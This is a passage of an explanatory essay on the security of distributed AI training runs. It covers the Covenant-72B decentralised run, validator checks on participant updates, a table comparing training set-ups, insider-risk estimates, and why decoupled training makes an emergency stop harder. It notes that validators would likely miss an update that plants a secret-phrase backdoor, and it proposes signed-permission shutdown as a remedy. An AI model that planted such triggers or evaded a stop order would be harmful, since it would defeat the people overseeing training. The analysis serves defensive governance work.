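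These networks still have points where someone could intervene. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. A government could have pressured Cloudflare or traced the chips' buyers. A determined group could switch to another storage service, but replacing the chips would be much harder.

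The organisers had no way to vet participants, so they checked the updates using a program called a validator. Each round, it tested some of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and excluded poor ones. It also checked that participants were training on the data they had been given. These checks stop freeloaders and crude sabotage, but would probably miss an update that improved the model in general while training it to misbehave when given a secret phrase.

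The organisers never aimed to contain the model. They published the final version and its checkpoints, so anyone could get the weights without stealing them, and the release can't be undone. This does little harm when the model is about as capable as those from 2023, but it would matter much more if a similar group trained a model that could break into companies' computer systems on its own.

### Comparing the arrangements

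| | One controlled site | Rented cloud | Several sites, one owner | Internet, many owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Fewest copies and links to protect | Depends on two companies' security | A copy at each site, plus the links | Nothing to steal if the weights are public; otherwise many weak points |
| Insiders | One vetted workforce | The landlord's staff as well as the developer's | A vetted workforce at each site | No vetting |
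| Physical loss | One attack can end the run | The provider may have chips elsewhere | The other sites can continue | Very hard to destroy |
| Emergency stop | One order at one site | Developer or landlord can stop it | Every site must obey | Participants can ignore the order |
| Outside inspection | One place to visit, if the owner agrees | The landlord's records give a second account | Several visits, but the sites are easy to find | Open records, perhaps, but no single place to visit |
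| Cost and speed | Limited by local power; no long links | Quickest to start | Cheap links, but security costs repeat at each site | Cheap to join; least efficient |

Extra sites weaken the protection against insiders. Suppose that each site has 50 people who can handle the weights, each with the same invented 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile as before. Going from one site to eight raises the chance of at least one hostile person from about 5 to 33 per cent. Requiring two people at the same site for every sensitive action reduces the risk a lot, but the chance that some site has a hostile pair still rises about eightfold, from about 0.1 to 0.9 per cent.

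The advantage of several sites is that one attack, such as the drone strikes in the Gulf, doesn't end the training run. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work when its chips were divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional cluster that could drop broken sections and keep running.

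The same resilience makes an emergency stop harder. In conventional training, every site has to take part in every step, so a safety officer can stall the whole run by cutting off one site. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue with a single working group. Turning off the syncer wouldn't stop the run at once, because each group has its own copy of the model and doesn't wait for the syncer. The safety department would have to reach every site, since shutting down seven out of eight would still leave a complete model running at the last one.

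An operator with several sites could solve this by having each site train only while it keeps receiving fresh, signed permission from the safety department, perhaps every ten minutes, and halt if none arrives. A cut cable would then stop training at that site even when nothing was wrong with the training itself, and the company would lose some of the resilience it had paid for. The operator should also test the system by withholding permission without warning and measuring how long the last chip takes to stop.
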